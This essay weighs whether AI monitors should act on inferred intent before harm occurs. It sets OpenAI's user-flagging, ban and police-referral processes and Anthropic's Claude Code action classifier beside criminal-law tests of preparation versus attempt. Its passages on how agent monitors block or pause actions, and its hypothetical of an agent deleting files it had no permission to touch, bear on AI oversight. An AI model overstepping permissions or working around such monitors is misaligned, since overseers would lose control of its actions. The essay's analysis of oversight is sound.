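# Should AI Monitors Act on Inferred Intent Before Harm Occurs?

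## What does it mean for a monitor to act on inferred intent?

AI companies use monitors to watch how people use their systems and what AI agents do. Agents are language models that carry out tasks with tools such as a command line. A monitor is usually a classifier (a program that sorts text or actions into categories) or another language model, and it can raise an alarm or step in. Some monitors respond to harm that has already happened, while others respond earlier, to inferred intent, which is the purpose they attribute to a user or an agent based on words and behaviour. People disagree about how much a company may do based on inferred intent.

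A user might ask ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, how the gunman in a past mass shooting got his weapons and what equipment he carried. That user could be a novelist, a criminology student, or someone who intends to carry out a similar shooting. A monitor that has only this message cannot tell which. It needs more information, perhaps the user's earlier chats, a remark about a particular school, or an estimate of the user's age.

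### Act, intention and prediction

A monitor can respond to a harmful act, to an intention, or to a statistical prediction about a kind of person. A harmful act has already happened, as when a user sends a threat to a real person or an agent deletes files it had no permission to touch. With an intention, the harm has not happened yet. The user may state the intention outright, or the monitor may infer it from a series of questions that fits someone planning harm better than someone writing a novel. Even a stated intention needs interpreting, since people vent, joke and write fiction. A statistical prediction need not concern the individual's purposes at all. The monitor places the user in a group based on how they write or behave, and the company treats them as it treats that group.

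Criminal law distinguishes the guilty act (actus reus), which is the forbidden conduct, from the guilty mind (mens rea), which is the state of mind that makes the conduct blameworthy, such as intention or recklessness. Most serious crimes require both. A monitor that stops an agent halfway through deleting a database is responding to an act, and the agent's purpose may hardly matter. A monitor that acts on inferred intent has some evidence of a guilty mind but little or no guilty act, and one that acts on a prediction about a group has neither.

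The line between act and intention is hard to draw when the evidence is words. The law can punish a threat sent to its target, while the same sentence in a private diary is at most evidence of what the writer was thinking. Nobody has settled whether text typed to a chatbot is more like the sent threat or the diary entry. *Think Your AI Conversations Are Private?* (Tech Times UK, 2026) describes a woman's arrest in Florida that falls somewhere between the two. According to the arrest report, the safety systems around Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, flagged alleged threats against a sheriff's office, and human review and police involvement followed. The outlet's headline describes the woman as using Claude as a diary. Anthropic has not confirmed the case, so the article is weak evidence of how its monitoring works, but it does illustrate the difficulty.

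OpenAI's announcement of 30 October 2026 on violence and weapons combines several of these grounds and applies directly to the user who asks about the gunman. ChatGPT will no longer reconstruct past mass attacks, including which weapons the attackers used and how they obtained them, and it will avoid detailed comparisons of how much harm different attacks caused. These limits hold "regardless of a user's age or reason for asking", as Constantin reported in *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT’s limits on weapons and past mass attacks* (2026), even where the detail is available elsewhere online. People can still ask how an attack affected its victims and how to spot warning signs. On this topic, OpenAI no longer has to infer intent, because a novelist or a student gets the same reduced answer as someone planning an attack.

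Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) reports OpenAI's announcement that ChatGPT will answer more conservatively on anything a user could misuse when that user's recent chats show warning signs of possible violence. This is a response to inferred intent. OpenAI did not define the warning signs and said it was still working on how to recognise them reliably.

Under-18s face a further limit. ChatGPT will give them less practical information about weapons and security systems, even when their questions appear harmless and show no sign of violent intent, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT* (2026). OpenAI often has to estimate who is under 18. Its age-prediction system continually checks new signals, such as behaviour, and moves users it classes as minors into the teen version of ChatGPT. Adults who are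 misclassified can prove their age through Persona, an outside verification company, but OpenAI gave no figure for how many adults this affects. Predicting a user's age is much milder than predicting that a particular teenager will hurt someone, and the restriction resembles an age limit on buying knives. Still, a sixteen-year-old with an innocent question gets a less complete answer because the system has put him in the under-18 group.

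### How OpenAI reviews a flag

A monitor is only one way a company can intervene. OpenAI's *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025) lists monitoring of live use as the last of four steps, after two stages of training and a round of testing. ChatGPT may therefore refuse a request because it was trained to, before any separate monitor flags it. The user usually cannot tell whether the refusal came from training or from a monitor.

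OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety*, published in April 2026, gives the fullest description of what happens after an alarm. Automated systems scan what users write and how they behave. These systems include misuse classifiers, which are monitors that judge whether a user is seeking help with something harmful, as well as reasoning models, blocklists and tools that match files against known harmful material. When any of them flags an account or conversation, trained staff read the exchange, the conversation around it and any pattern over time. The reviewers can find a violation, judge that the user may carry out an act of violence, pass the case on for closer human review, or dismiss it as low risk. A smaller set of cases goes to an in-depth investigation that uses structured criteria.

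OpenAI includes human review because automated systems may pick up signals "without fully capturing intent or nuance". It reviews whole conversations because a message can look harmless alone but worrying as part of a pattern. Both reasons seem right, but they conflict slightly. Six months of conversations about a book on a shooting would give the reviewer more context for clearing the novelist, but also give the monitor more material in which to find a worrying pattern.

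Three terms help describe how often the process goes wrong. A false positive is an alarm about a user or an agent that was not going to do harm. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct. The base rate is the share of watched cases in which someone is planning the harm, and when it is very low, even an accurate monitor can raise mostly false alarms. OpenAI's April account gives no figures for any of these. The company has promised a Community Safety Report with "relevant data" in early 2027 but has not listed the measures it will contain, as Rijo noted in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (2026).

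### What can happen to a user

The mildest response is a more cautious answer. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) describes a training method called safe completions, under which the model may give a partial or high-level answer in place of detail that could be unsafe. The novelist gets a vaguer paragraph and can often find the missing detail in a library or through a search engine. But the novelist may never learn that a fuller answer existed, and so would not know there was a decision to appeal.

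Users can at least see a refusal. According to OpenAI's *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals*, the company typically either warns the user of a possible policy breach or blocks the model from responding, and it may also prevent the user from sharing the chat. A wrongly suspected user may feel annoyed and perhaps accused, but can then rephrase or explain the question, as can someone who is planning harm.

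The October announcement added a stronger step. According to Constantin, ChatGPT will be able to end a conversation automatically if the user seems fixated on violence or on seriously harming someone, and after several such endings OpenAI may temporarily pause the account. Because a pause is temporary, the harm seems small, but it may be larger for some of the people most likely to trigger one. A classifier could wrongly flag an assault survivor who keeps returning to what happened as fixated on violence, and the survivor would lose the conversation at a bad moment. Because the ending is automatic, a human reviewer would presumably see the case only afterwards, if at all.

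A ban goes further. OpenAI disables the account, may ban the user's other accounts, and takes steps to detect and stop new ones. A wrongly suspected user loses the service and any work that depended on it. OpenAI accepts appeals, so a ban is reversible in principle. It is unclear how well appeals work in practice, since that depends on how carefully each case is reviewed, and the October announcement did not include even a count of bans.

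The remaining responses involve other people, which makes mistakes much harder to undo. OpenAI's parental controls let a parent link their account to a teenager's. The parent cannot read the chats, but may get an alert when the system and human reviewers detect signs of acute distress. Since July 2026, OpenAI has also notified parents when it shuts a linked teenager's account for breaking its rules on violence (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI will start notifying parents if their teen has been kicked off*). OpenAI can restore an account after a mistaken ban, but the parent will still remember being told that their child was banned over violence, and the effect on the child depends a great deal on the parent.

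OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes the equivalent feature for adults, which was designed with careful attention to the risk of error. It covers only self-harm. The user chooses the contact in advance and can remove that person at any time. If the monitor detects a serious concern, ChatGPT first tells the user that a notice may go out, and then a small trained team reviews the situation, which it aims to do in under an hour. The notice gives a general reason and no transcript. OpenAI concedes that a notice may not always match what the person is going through. Since the user has consented and gets a warning, a mistaken notice will often lead only to an awkward phone call. A teenager whose parent learns of a ban has less of this protection.

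Alerts can also fail to arrive. The Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the advocacy group Common Sense Media, tested more than 4,000 prompts on accounts registered to users aged 13 to 17. It found that newly created accounts linked to parents produced no alerts in its test conversations about suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Tightens ChatGPT Weapons Rules for Teens and Adds Violence Safeguards* (2026). OpenAI disputed the findings, saying much of the testing may have ended before the parental controls were fully active. If the institute is right, the harm from false alarms has to be weighed against missed alerts in cases where a parent would badly want to know.

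The most severe response is a referral, in which a company reports a user to the police without a legal demand. OpenAI made more than 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026. After an earlier one, police in Espírito Santo, a state in Brazil, arrested a farmer aged 36. The authorities accused him of using ChatGPT for two months to discuss killing his eight-year-old son and attacking the police. OpenAI passed information to the FBI, which forwarded it to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. Rijo reports that the man spent 54 days in custody and was released with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and argues that OpenAI handed over only what the man typed, without ChatGPT's replies. The referral may have prevented a murder. But if it was a mistake, an appeal to OpenAI cannot undo his time in custody, because police and courts make the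 decisions that matter after a referral.

### What can happen to an agent

When the monitor watches an agent, a false alarm mainly burdens the people whose work the agent was doing. The lightest intervention is to ask them for approval. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, was built to do this before running a command or changing a file. Each request takes only a moment, but repeated requests can lead to what Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes as approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. The Decoder's *Claude Code's new Auto Mode tries to balance safety and speed* reports that many developers turn the prompts off. Too many false alarms can therefore leave the user with no check at all.

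Anthropic's alternative, now the default on several of its plans, uses a classifier to check each action before it runs. The classifier blocks actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. The agent then usually looks for a safer route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in total, the system goes back to manual approval. This monitor mainly judges the action, so it can stop a destructive command without settling why the agent issued it.

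A monitor's decision to pause a session usually depends on a judgement about what the agent's actions will lead to. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a monitor for agents that work alone for hours or days. It reviews the whole course of the work, because steps that look acceptable individually can add up to something the user would never have approved. OpenAI frames the question as "what outcome is this sequence of actions working toward?", which is in effect a question about inferred intent. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who can inspect the record and, if the alarm was false, let the agent continue after some delay. The first version was deliberately conservative, and OpenAI has since been tuning it to interrupt less.

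Halting an activity inside the company is a more serious step, and there the burden of proof shifts to showing that the alarm is false. Under the rules in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), a likely breach of a critical security boundary during training or testing pages the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the flag is a false positive, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity, so doubt counts against the agent. Users get the benefit of the doubt, at least on paper, because OpenAI reports someone to the police only when it sees signs of an imminent and credible risk. A mistaken halt can waste a lot of researchers' time and computing capacity, but the team can restart the work once it has cleared the alarm.

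## Where does criminal law draw the line between preparing and attempting?

English and American courts have spent more than two centuries deciding how far a person must go towards a crime before the state may punish them for attempting it. An attempt is conduct, done with intent to commit a crime, that goes far enough towards the crime to be punishable. Preparation is what a person does earlier to get ready for the crime, and it can't be punished as an attempt. Judges and legislators have given several different answers about how far is far enough.

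### From thoughts to acts

A maxim of Roman law from the third-century jurist Ulpian holds that nobody is punished for their thoughts. English judges accepted the maxim, but for a long time they had no general offence of attempt. Lawyers usually trace that offence to *R v Scofield* (1784). The prosecution alleged that Scofield had put a lighted candle among combustible material in a house he occupied, intending to burn it down, but did not allege that the house had burned. Lord Mansfield agreed that intention alone was not punishable, but said that once a person had acted, a criminal purpose could make an otherwise innocent act a crime.

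In *R v Higgins* (1801), the defendant was convicted of urging a servant to steal from his master, though nobody alleged that the servant had stolen anything. The defence argued that he had only intended a crime and had not acted. Lord Kenyon replied that soliciting the servant was an act, and the court upheld the conviction. So words can be criminal conduct, at least when the speaker uses them to recruit someone who could carry out the crime, but a person who describes a plan to a chatbot is usually not recruiting anybody.

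These two cases established that a person could be guilty without completing the crime and that some act was necessary, but they did not settle which act. Most crimes begin with acts that nobody would want to prosecute on their own, such as buying matches in the case of arson.

### How much is left to do

The strictest test came from *R v Eagleton* (1854). A baker who had agreed to supply bread to the poor of a parish delivered loaves that were too light. The parish's relieving officer credited him with the full weight, but the parish had not yet paid him. Baron Parke, speaking for nine judges, held that the baker had attempted to obtain the money by fraud because he had done "the last act, depending on himself". If the baker had still needed to make out a further account or hand in vouchers, the judges would have thought the credit too remote from the payment to count as an attempt.

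Mr Justice Rooney quoted that passage in *The King v Sean Farrell and Ciaran Maguire* (2025), a Crown Court in Northern Ireland ruling about a car bomb. He also quoted Lord Diplock's version from *Director of Public Prosecutions v Stonehouse* (1978), in which the offender must have "crossed the Rubicon and burnt his boats". John Stonehouse was a politician who had faked his own drowning so that his wife, who knew nothing of the plan, would claim on his life insurance. He had finished his part of the plan, although she had not yet made a claim.

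The last-act test is fairly easy to apply, and it leaves people free to turn back until the end. But the police would often have to wait until someone was about to get hurt. Rooney adopted a passage from the textbook *Smith, Hogan and Ormerod's Criminal Law* which points out that even crooking a finger around a trigger only prepares for pulling it.

Oliver Wendell Holmes, then chief justice of Massachusetts, put the line somewhat earlier in *Commonwealth v. Peaslee* (1901). Peaslee had arranged combustibles in a building so that a candle would set them alight, and offered to pay an employee to light it. The employee refused. The two men later drove to within about a quarter of a mile of the building, where Peaslee said he had changed his mind and turned back. Holmes treated the question as one of degree. Preparation could amount to an attempt if it came very near to the crime, even if the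 person still had to decide to finish it. The court still set the verdict aside, because the indictment mentioned the combustibles but not the offer or the drive.

This test is usually called the "dangerous proximity" test, after Holmes's 1912 dissent in *Hyde v. United States*, where he required a "dangerous proximity to success". A court applying it considers how serious and how probable the harm is, as well as how close the defendant came to completing the crime. It can therefore find an attempted murder at a stage that would be too early for an attempted theft.

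New York's highest court adopted the phrase in *People v. Rizzo* (1927), requiring acts so near to the crime that it would in all reasonable probability have happened without timely interference. Judge Crane conceded that "minds differ over proximity". The test also leaves a good deal to luck. Two people with the same plan and the same gun may get different verdicts because one intended victim stayed home that morning.

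### How clearly the conduct shows the purpose

Under the tests in *Eagleton* and *Rizzo*, a court looks at what the defendant still had left to do when arrested. John Salmond, a New Zealand judge, looked instead at what the defendant had already done and whether it revealed the purpose. In *R v Barker* (1924), he held that an unfulfilled criminal purpose was punishable only if the defendant had shown it "not by his words merely" but by acts that themselves made it clear. This is called the unequivocality test. Salmond's textbook on jurisprudence gives the example of buying matches to burn a haystack, which fails the test because people buy matches for many other reasons.

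Salmond's rule strongly protects anyone whose words the police have misunderstood. It also lets some obviously guilty people go, since few acts have only one possible meaning. A man who strikes a match beside a haystack might want to light his pipe, so under a strict reading he would escape conviction even if he had told a friend he was about to burn the haystack. New Zealand's parliament dropped the requirement in the Crimes Act 1961, so an act there can be an attempt whether or not it shows the intent unequivocally.

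The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, proposed a compromise in its Model Penal Code of 1962, a template for state legislatures. Under section 5.01, the defendant must have the criminal purpose and take a "substantial step" towards the crime. The step must be "strongly corroborative" of that purpose. The conduct must therefore support the other evidence of purpose, such as a confession or an accomplice's testimony, but need not prove the purpose alone.

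The Code lists examples of conduct that can be enough:

- lying in wait for the intended victim, or searching for or following them
- luring the victim to the place intended for the crime
- scouting that place
- unlawfully entering a building or vehicle where the crime is to happen
- possessing materials designed for the crime, or with no lawful use in the circumstances
- possessing, collecting or making materials at or near the scene, if that serves no lawful purpose
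- asking an innocent person to carry out part of the crime

If conduct on the list strongly corroborates the purpose, a judge cannot rule it insufficient as a matter of law. Whoever decides the facts, usually a jury, can still find that the step was not substantial. Conduct that is not on the list can also qualify.

The drafters first rejected six earlier approaches, summarised in *United States v. Jackson* (1977), a decision of the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York. These included proximity, unequivocality, a test of whether the defendant would probably have stopped without outside interruption, and a test of whether he had passed the point at which an ordinary citizen would reconsider. The drafters wanted to shift the emphasis from what remained to be done to what the person had already done. They expected this to widen liability in the normal case and to let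 the police arrest dangerous people sooner.

"Substantial" is hardly more precise than "near", and the Second Circuit accepted that it was a matter of degree. Corroboration can also become circular. If a man writes in his diary that he will bomb a railway station and then walks slowly through it, the walk looks like scouting to someone who thinks the diary is sincere, and like waiting for a train to someone who doesn't. The more strongly an observer believes in the man's purpose, the more the same walk seems to confirm it.

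### Two planned robberies in New York

In both *Rizzo* and *Jackson*, armed men drove around New York looking to commit a robbery. Rizzo and three others, two of whom had guns, wanted to steal a payroll of about $1,200 that Charles Rao was due to carry from a bank for the United Lathing Company. Robert Jackson, Martin Allen and their accomplice Vanessa Hodges wanted to steal the weekend deposits at a Brooklyn branch of the Manufacturers Hanover bank. They had a sawed-off shotgun, materials for masks, and handcuffs for the manager.

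Rizzo's group never found Rao, their intended victim. They drove to the bank and then to several of the company's building sites, with Rizzo there to point him out. Two police officers followed them and arrested all four as Rizzo ran into a building. Rao was not inside, and apparently nobody had yet withdrawn the payroll money.

Jackson's group did find their bank, on 14 June 1976, but they arrived too late to go in with the manager as planned. They came back later, checked on the deposits and decided they needed another man. They recruited William Scott in Coney Island, collected a second shotgun and returned. Allen went inside to look for cameras while Jackson covered the car's number plate with a false cardboard one. Scott then reported that the tellers were separating the deposits and that customers had come in. Hodges proposed waiting a week, and the others agreed.

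Later that week, police arrested Hodges over a different robbery and she began helping the FBI. On Sunday, Allen told her he would not go ahead with the bank robbery because he feared agents might be watching. The three men came to the bank anyway on Monday 21 June. FBI agents watched their car circle the bank and park nearby, once for nearly thirty minutes, while Scott stood on the corner with a cup of coffee. When the men noticed the surveillance, they sped off. The agents stopped them and found two loaded shotguns, a toy revolver, handcuffs and masks in the car.

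The New York Court of Appeals reversed Rizzo's conviction. It had no doubt that he meant to commit robbery, but held that he could not come dangerously near to robbing someone he had not found. The court compared him to a man who arms himself and goes out to kill an enemy but cannot find him. The Second Circuit upheld two attempted robbery convictions each for Jackson, Allen and Scott, one for each Monday. They had scouted the bank and carried equipment that had no lawful use in the circumstances. Under the Model Penal Code, either the scouting or the equipment was enough if it strongly corroborated their purpose.

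The Code would probably have changed the result for Rizzo, because searching for the intended victim is on its list. Whether Jackson's group would have gone free under the proximity test is less certain, because they had located both the bank and the money, and the trial judge found that only outside events had stopped them each time. A court following *Rizzo* might have convicted them for the second Monday, when they sat armed near the bank, but hesitated over the first, when they looked at the conditions and drove away. The two cases show a real difference between the tests, but their facts differ too.

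Courts can also reach different results under the substantial step test itself. In *United States v. Still* (1988), police found a man in a van about 200 feet from a bank, with a blond wig, a fake bomb and a note demanding money. He told them they had caught him five minutes before he was going to rob it. Although his confession was excellent evidence of his purpose, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, reversed his conviction for attempted bank robbery because he had made no move towards the bank.

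Judge Crane opened his judgment in *Rizzo* by praising the police for "preventing the commission of a serious crime", then reversed the conviction for attempted robbery. He saw no contradiction, because he thought the police could be right to stop the men before they had done enough to be guilty of an attempt.

### England's merely preparatory acts

The *Criminal Attempts Act 1981* replaced the common-law offence of attempt in England and Wales. Under section 1, a person who intends to commit an offence is guilty of attempting it if they do an act that is "more than merely preparatory". The judge decides whether there is enough evidence for a jury to find that the act went that far, and the jury decides whether it did. An attempt generally carries the same maximum penalty as the completed offence, and attempted murder can bring life imprisonment.

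In *R v Gullefer* (1990), Lord Lane read the new words as a middle course. Gullefer had bet £18 on a greyhound race, then climbed onto the trackside fence and waved his arms at the dogs, hoping the stewards would void the race so he could recover his stake. The Court of Appeal found this merely preparatory to theft. Lord Lane said that a defendant need not have reached the point of no return but must have "embarked upon the crime proper", a phrase that has not been easy to apply.

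In *R v Campbell* (1991), police expecting a robbery arrested a man within about a yard of a post office door. He had an imitation gun and a threatening note. He admitted planning to rob the post office but said he had given up the idea and was going back to his motorcycle. The Court of Appeal quashed his conviction for attempted robbery because he had never entered the post office, where he could have carried out the robbery.

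Geddes got further, entering a school with a large kitchen knife, rope and masking tape in a rucksack. The evidence indicated that he had positioned himself in a lavatory cubicle. A jury convicted him in 1996 of attempting to imprison a child. The appeal judges accepted that his intention was clear but again quashed the conviction, as the Court of Appeal in Northern Ireland recounted in *The Queen v Michael Anthony Stone* (2011). He had equipped himself and got into position, but he had not spoken to or confronted any pupil.

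Jones, by comparison, had reached his victim. He had bought a gun, shortened its barrel, loaded it, put on a disguise and gone to a school, where he got into the victim's car and pointed the gun at him. The victim disarmed him in a struggle. Jones argued that he had not attempted murder because he still had to release the safety catch, put his finger on the trigger and pull it. In 1990 the Court of Appeal treated everything up to his arrival at the school as preparation, but held that a jury could find attempted murder once he had got into the car and pointed the gun.

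The three cases fit together if "embarking on the crime" requires some contact with the victim or entry to the target building. Police who want an attempt charge would then have to wait until that point, leaving potential victims in danger. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, criticised *Geddes* as far too narrow in *Conspiracy and Attempts* (2009). In its example, a would-be strangler creeps up behind his victim and takes his hands out of his pockets, but a police officer seizes them just before he strikes. On the reasoning in *Geddes*, he is not guilty of attempted murder because he has not yet tried to strangle anyone, which seems absurd.

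The Law Commission had earlier proposed limiting attempt to the final act and creating a separate offence of "criminal preparation" for conduct just before it. It dropped the plan after most of the lawyers and judges it consulted opposed it. It was most persuaded by the objection that the courts had usually read the 1981 Act broadly and that Parliament could fill particular gaps. Parliament had already filled the one left by *Geddes* when it created an offence in 2003 of trespassing with intent to commit a sexual offence. The Commission also thought the Act's vague wording useful because it lets a court draw the line differently according to the harm intended.

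More recent judgments lean towards the broader reading. Farrell and Maguire were accused of helping a man named McVeigh, who crouched beneath a police officer's car in 2015 with a working bomb until she saw him and banged on her window. The defence argued that at least four steps remained, including attaching and arming the bomb, and compared them to loading and pointing a gun. The Crown Court in Northern Ireland, applying a law with the same wording as the 1981 Act, found that McVeigh had done enough for attempted murder. The judge, Rooney, considered the journey to the house merely preparatory, but thought McVeigh was carrying out his plan from the moment he left his own vehicle with the bomb. He described *Geddes* as a narrow decision, arguably out of line with recent ones.

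Distance alone does not settle such cases. Rooney relied on *R v MS* (2021), in which the Court of Appeal said that a would-be killer will often need to be close to the victim to have begun an attempt, while a parent trying to abduct a child overseas may have begun one a long way from the port. The court thought that no single factor could work for every offence. It was probably right, but this makes the law hard to predict and leaves no precise threshold for others to copy.

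### When the only evidence is text

The choice of test matters a great deal when the evidence is a chat log, because text can show a lot about a person's purpose without showing how close they are to acting. If the ChatGPT user who asks how a past gunman got his weapons adds that he hates the staff at a particular school and wants them dead, the evidence of purpose becomes much stronger, but it is still unclear whether he owns a gun or has ever been near the building. Even if he writes that he bought a rifle yesterday, that may not be true. The police could check, but a monitor reading the conversation usually could not.

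Under a proximity test, most such users would fall far short of an attempt. Salmond's test would exclude them more firmly, since he did not accept words alone. The substantial step test looks more promising for a monitor because it puts more weight on purpose, but it also requires conduct that corroborates the purpose. If a chat is the only evidence, the same sentences must both show the purpose and count as the conduct that corroborates it. Asking for information might occasionally resemble scouting a target, particularly if the questions concern one building's locks and guards, but a general question about an old attack is much weaker evidence.

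*Stone* shows that a court can use a defendant's writing as evidence of intent without treating it as the attempt. Michael Stone, a loyalist, went to the Northern Ireland Assembly in 2006 with home-made bombs and knives. On the way, he gave a taxi driver two letters to post to newspapers, which said he meant to assassinate the politicians Gerry Adams and Martin McGuinness. At trial he said his actions were performance art. The letters helped to defeat that explanation, because they would not arrive until the next morning and so could hardly have added to a performance. The Court of Appeal in Northern Ireland relied on his lighting the fuse of a bomb, meant to create a diversion, as the attempt. It expressed no view on whether anything he had done before that was enough, including writing down his plan and carrying the weapons into the building.

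In England, a person who admits intending to commit a crime is not guilty of attempting it unless they also did something more than merely preparatory. *Mason v Director of Public Prosecutions* (2009) concerned a man who told the police that someone had threatened him with a knife and taken his car just as he opened its door. He was convicted of attempting to drive while over the alcohol limit. He admitted that he had intended to drive, but the High Court quashed the conviction because opening the door was merely preparatory.

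Evidence of intention may still affect how a court sees an ambiguous act. Card and Molloy (2018), in *Card, Cross & Jones Criminal Law*, regard the New Zealand decision *Johnston v R* as persuasive authority for England. It allowed the court to consider intention when deciding whether an act had gone beyond preparation. If English courts follow it, a message showing intention could make an ambiguous trip to a shop look more serious, but the message without any such act would not be an attempt.

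American courts have faced this question in cases about adults who contact children. In *United States v. Gladish* (2008), a man had explicit conversations online with a police officer posing as a 14-year-old girl and discussed travelling to meet her, but he made no arrangements. The Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, reversed his conviction for attempting to entice a minor. Judge Posner reasoned that if such talk counted as the substantial step, the requirement would disappear. A year earlier, in *United States v. Goetzke*, the Ninth Circuit had upheld a conviction under the same statute based on letters to a boy. People commit enticement by communicating, so words can come close to completing the crime. Telling a chatbot about a planned shooting is different because it is not part of carrying out the shooting.

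OpenAI requires signs of an imminent and credible risk before it reports a user to the police. This condition combines the two questions in the law of attempt. Imminence is about how near the harm is, and credibility is partly about how firm the user's purpose is. A chat log will often be better evidence of purpose than of nearness, so a reviewer who finds a threat convincing still has to ask whether it is imminent.

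### Changing one's mind

The Model Penal Code gives a defence, called renunciation, to a person who goes far enough to be guilty of an attempt but then abandons the crime. The change of mind must be both voluntary and complete. It is not voluntary if the person stops even partly because new circumstances have made the crime harder or detection more likely, so a burglar who leaves because he hears a siren has no defence. It is not complete if the person only postpones the crime until a better time or switches to a similar target. An accomplice who did not join in the change of mind remains liable.

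Under the rule on postponement, Jackson's group had not abandoned the robbery when they left the bank without robbing it on 14 June, because they planned to try again the following Monday. The Second Circuit concluded that they had reaffirmed their purpose, citing the stockings and gloves they bought afterwards for the next try.

Other courts refuse the defence of abandonment once the attempt is complete. A Californian mathematician named Staples rented an office above a bank vault and drilled holes part of the way through the floor. He then gave up, and later explained that he had decided life as a mathematician was better than life as a fugitive living on stolen money. His landlord found the holes. In *People v. Staples* (1970), a state appeals court upheld his conviction for attempted burglary because he had already gone beyond preparation when he drilled them. Under the Model Penal Code,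 he could have argued that he had renounced the plan.

England has no abandonment defence either. Parliament left it out of the 1981 Act, so a person who has done a more than merely preparatory act cannot undo the offence by stopping. A change of heart can still reduce the sentence, and it can also matter before the act becomes an attempt. In *Campbell*, the man outside the post office needed no such defence because the court found that he had not yet attempted anything. Fewer people need the defence when courts draw the line between preparation and attempt late. The Model Penal Code draws it earlier, so there is more reason to include the defence.

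Renunciation is hard to detect in a chat log. Someone who drops a violent plan may stop writing about it or delete the app without ever saying they have changed their mind. The messages describing the plan remain, and the silence afterwards could look the same to a monitor whether the person has given up or moved on to the next step.

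## Why does the law usually wait, and when does it step in earlier?

Legal philosophers treat the chance that a planner will change his mind as a main reason not to punish people early, though they disagree about how strong a reason it is. Some hold that a person who has only planned a crime does not yet deserve punishment. Others think he may well deserve it, and that courts hold back mainly because they cannot be sure what he was doing. A very good AI monitor might settle a court's doubts about what someone currently intends, but not about whether he will change his mind.

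### Waiting for the last act

The American legal theorists Larry Alexander and Kimberly Ferzan think courts should wait until almost the last moment before harm. *The Locus of Culpability* (Alexander, Ferzan and Morse, 2012) argues that a person becomes blameworthy only when he does something that creates an unjustified risk and puts it partly beyond his control. A man aiming a rifle at a neighbour can still lower it, but once he fires he can't stop the bullet, and on this theory he is equally to blame whether or not it hits. As Simons summarises the theory in *Retributivism Refined—or Run Amok?*, only the last act of creating a risk should be enough for liability. Jones, who got into his victim's car and pointed a loaded gun at him, would presumably be liable for risking an accidental shot, but not for attempted murder.

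*Risk and Inchoate Crimes* (Alexander and Ferzan, 2011) gives four reasons why the earlier stages do not deserve punishment. The planner can still change his mind. His intention is also conditional, even if he never states the conditions: a man who means to shoot his boss on Friday may not mean to do it if the boss turns up with a small child. Nobody knows yet what circumstances will make the act better or worse. Finally, intentions waver, so it is hard to say how much blame belongs to someone who firmly meant to do it for ten minutes on Tuesday, doubted it on Wednesday and half meant it again on Thursday.

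The police could still be justified in stopping the man with the rifle. Ferzan (2011) argues in *Inchoate Crimes at the Prevention/Punishment Divide* that the state should deal with unfinished crimes through prevention, because prevention can respond to an intention that is conditional, short-lived or abandoned. The state can release a detained man once he has given up his plan, whereas a conviction stays with him. She sees no reason in principle why criminal law's procedural guarantees could not apply to prevention too.

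Applied consistently, the theory is hard to accept in the case of the man with his finger on the trigger. Most people would say he has already done something terrible, and the chance that he might have relented seems a weak reason to call him blameless. The argument is more persuasive at earlier stages. A man who has described a shooting to a chatbot but owns no gun still has many decisions to make, and he could stop at any of them.

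### Is the planner already trying?

Gideon Yaffe, a philosopher at Yale Law School, starts from ordinary morality in *Criminal Attempts* (2014). He imagines a father who tells his daughter that she will get no ice cream if she jumps on the sofa. The father catches her as she charges at it, and she replies that he never told her not to try. She still deserves to lose the ice cream, because a ban on doing something already covers trying to do it. Yaffe calls this the Transfer Principle: if the state may legitimately criminalize some conduct, it may also criminalize attempts at it.

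Whether someone has attempted a crime depends on what counts as trying. In *Attempts* (2010), Yaffe argues that a person tries to commit a crime when his conduct is guided by an intention that commits him to every element of it. One element of theft is that the thing taken belongs to someone else. A traveller who reaches for a stranger's suitcase, reasonably believing that it is his own, is not committed to that element, so he has not attempted theft.

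This definition can cover acts long before the crime itself. In *Guiding Commitments and Criminal Liability for Attempts*, the legal philosopher Antony Duff tests it on an unfit man who decides to rob a shop. The man believes a new breakfast cereal will make him strong enough, and he struggles with a jammed wardrobe door to get the shoes he needs to go and buy it. His intention to rob guides what he does, so by Yaffe's definition he seems to be attempting robbery already. Yaffe would not have a court convict him. Yaffe thinks the law requires an act because acts are evidence of trying, and people open wardrobes for countless reasons. On Duff's reading of Yaffe, the man deserves as much censure as someone who completes the robbery, and the lack of proof is the only reason not to convict him.

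Duff thinks this is wrong. Anyone told that the man at the wardrobe was trying to rob a shop would feel misled. Duff accepts that the man is to blame for planning the robbery, but argues that crime in a liberal state must involve active engagement with the world people share. He compares the man to a sculptor who has barely touched the stone. For Duff, the act is therefore part of the wrong as well as evidence of it. He had worked towards this view in *Criminal Attempts* (1996), and he stood by it even after he became unhappy with much of the book. He admits he cannot say exactly where preparation ends.

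Suppose a monitor could read the robber's intention perfectly. If courts wait only because they lack evidence, they would have little reason not to convict him at the wardrobe. On Duff's view, the robber would still only be preparing. Yaffe regards action as indispensable evidence, so he need not accept that messages alone could ever be enough, but his account still makes the line depend on what courts can know. Duff's account fits the existing law better, because the judges in *Geddes* quashed the conviction of the man with the knife and rope even though they had no doubt about his intention.

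### The chance to stay innocent

Another argument for waiting is that it respects people's ability to choose. Zedner (2010), a criminal lawyer at Oxford, argues in *Pre-crime and pre-punishment* that punishing people before they have done wrong treats them as already guilty and takes away their chance to remain innocent. She calls this chance a "window of moral opportunity", a phrase she borrows from the philosopher Saul Smilansky.

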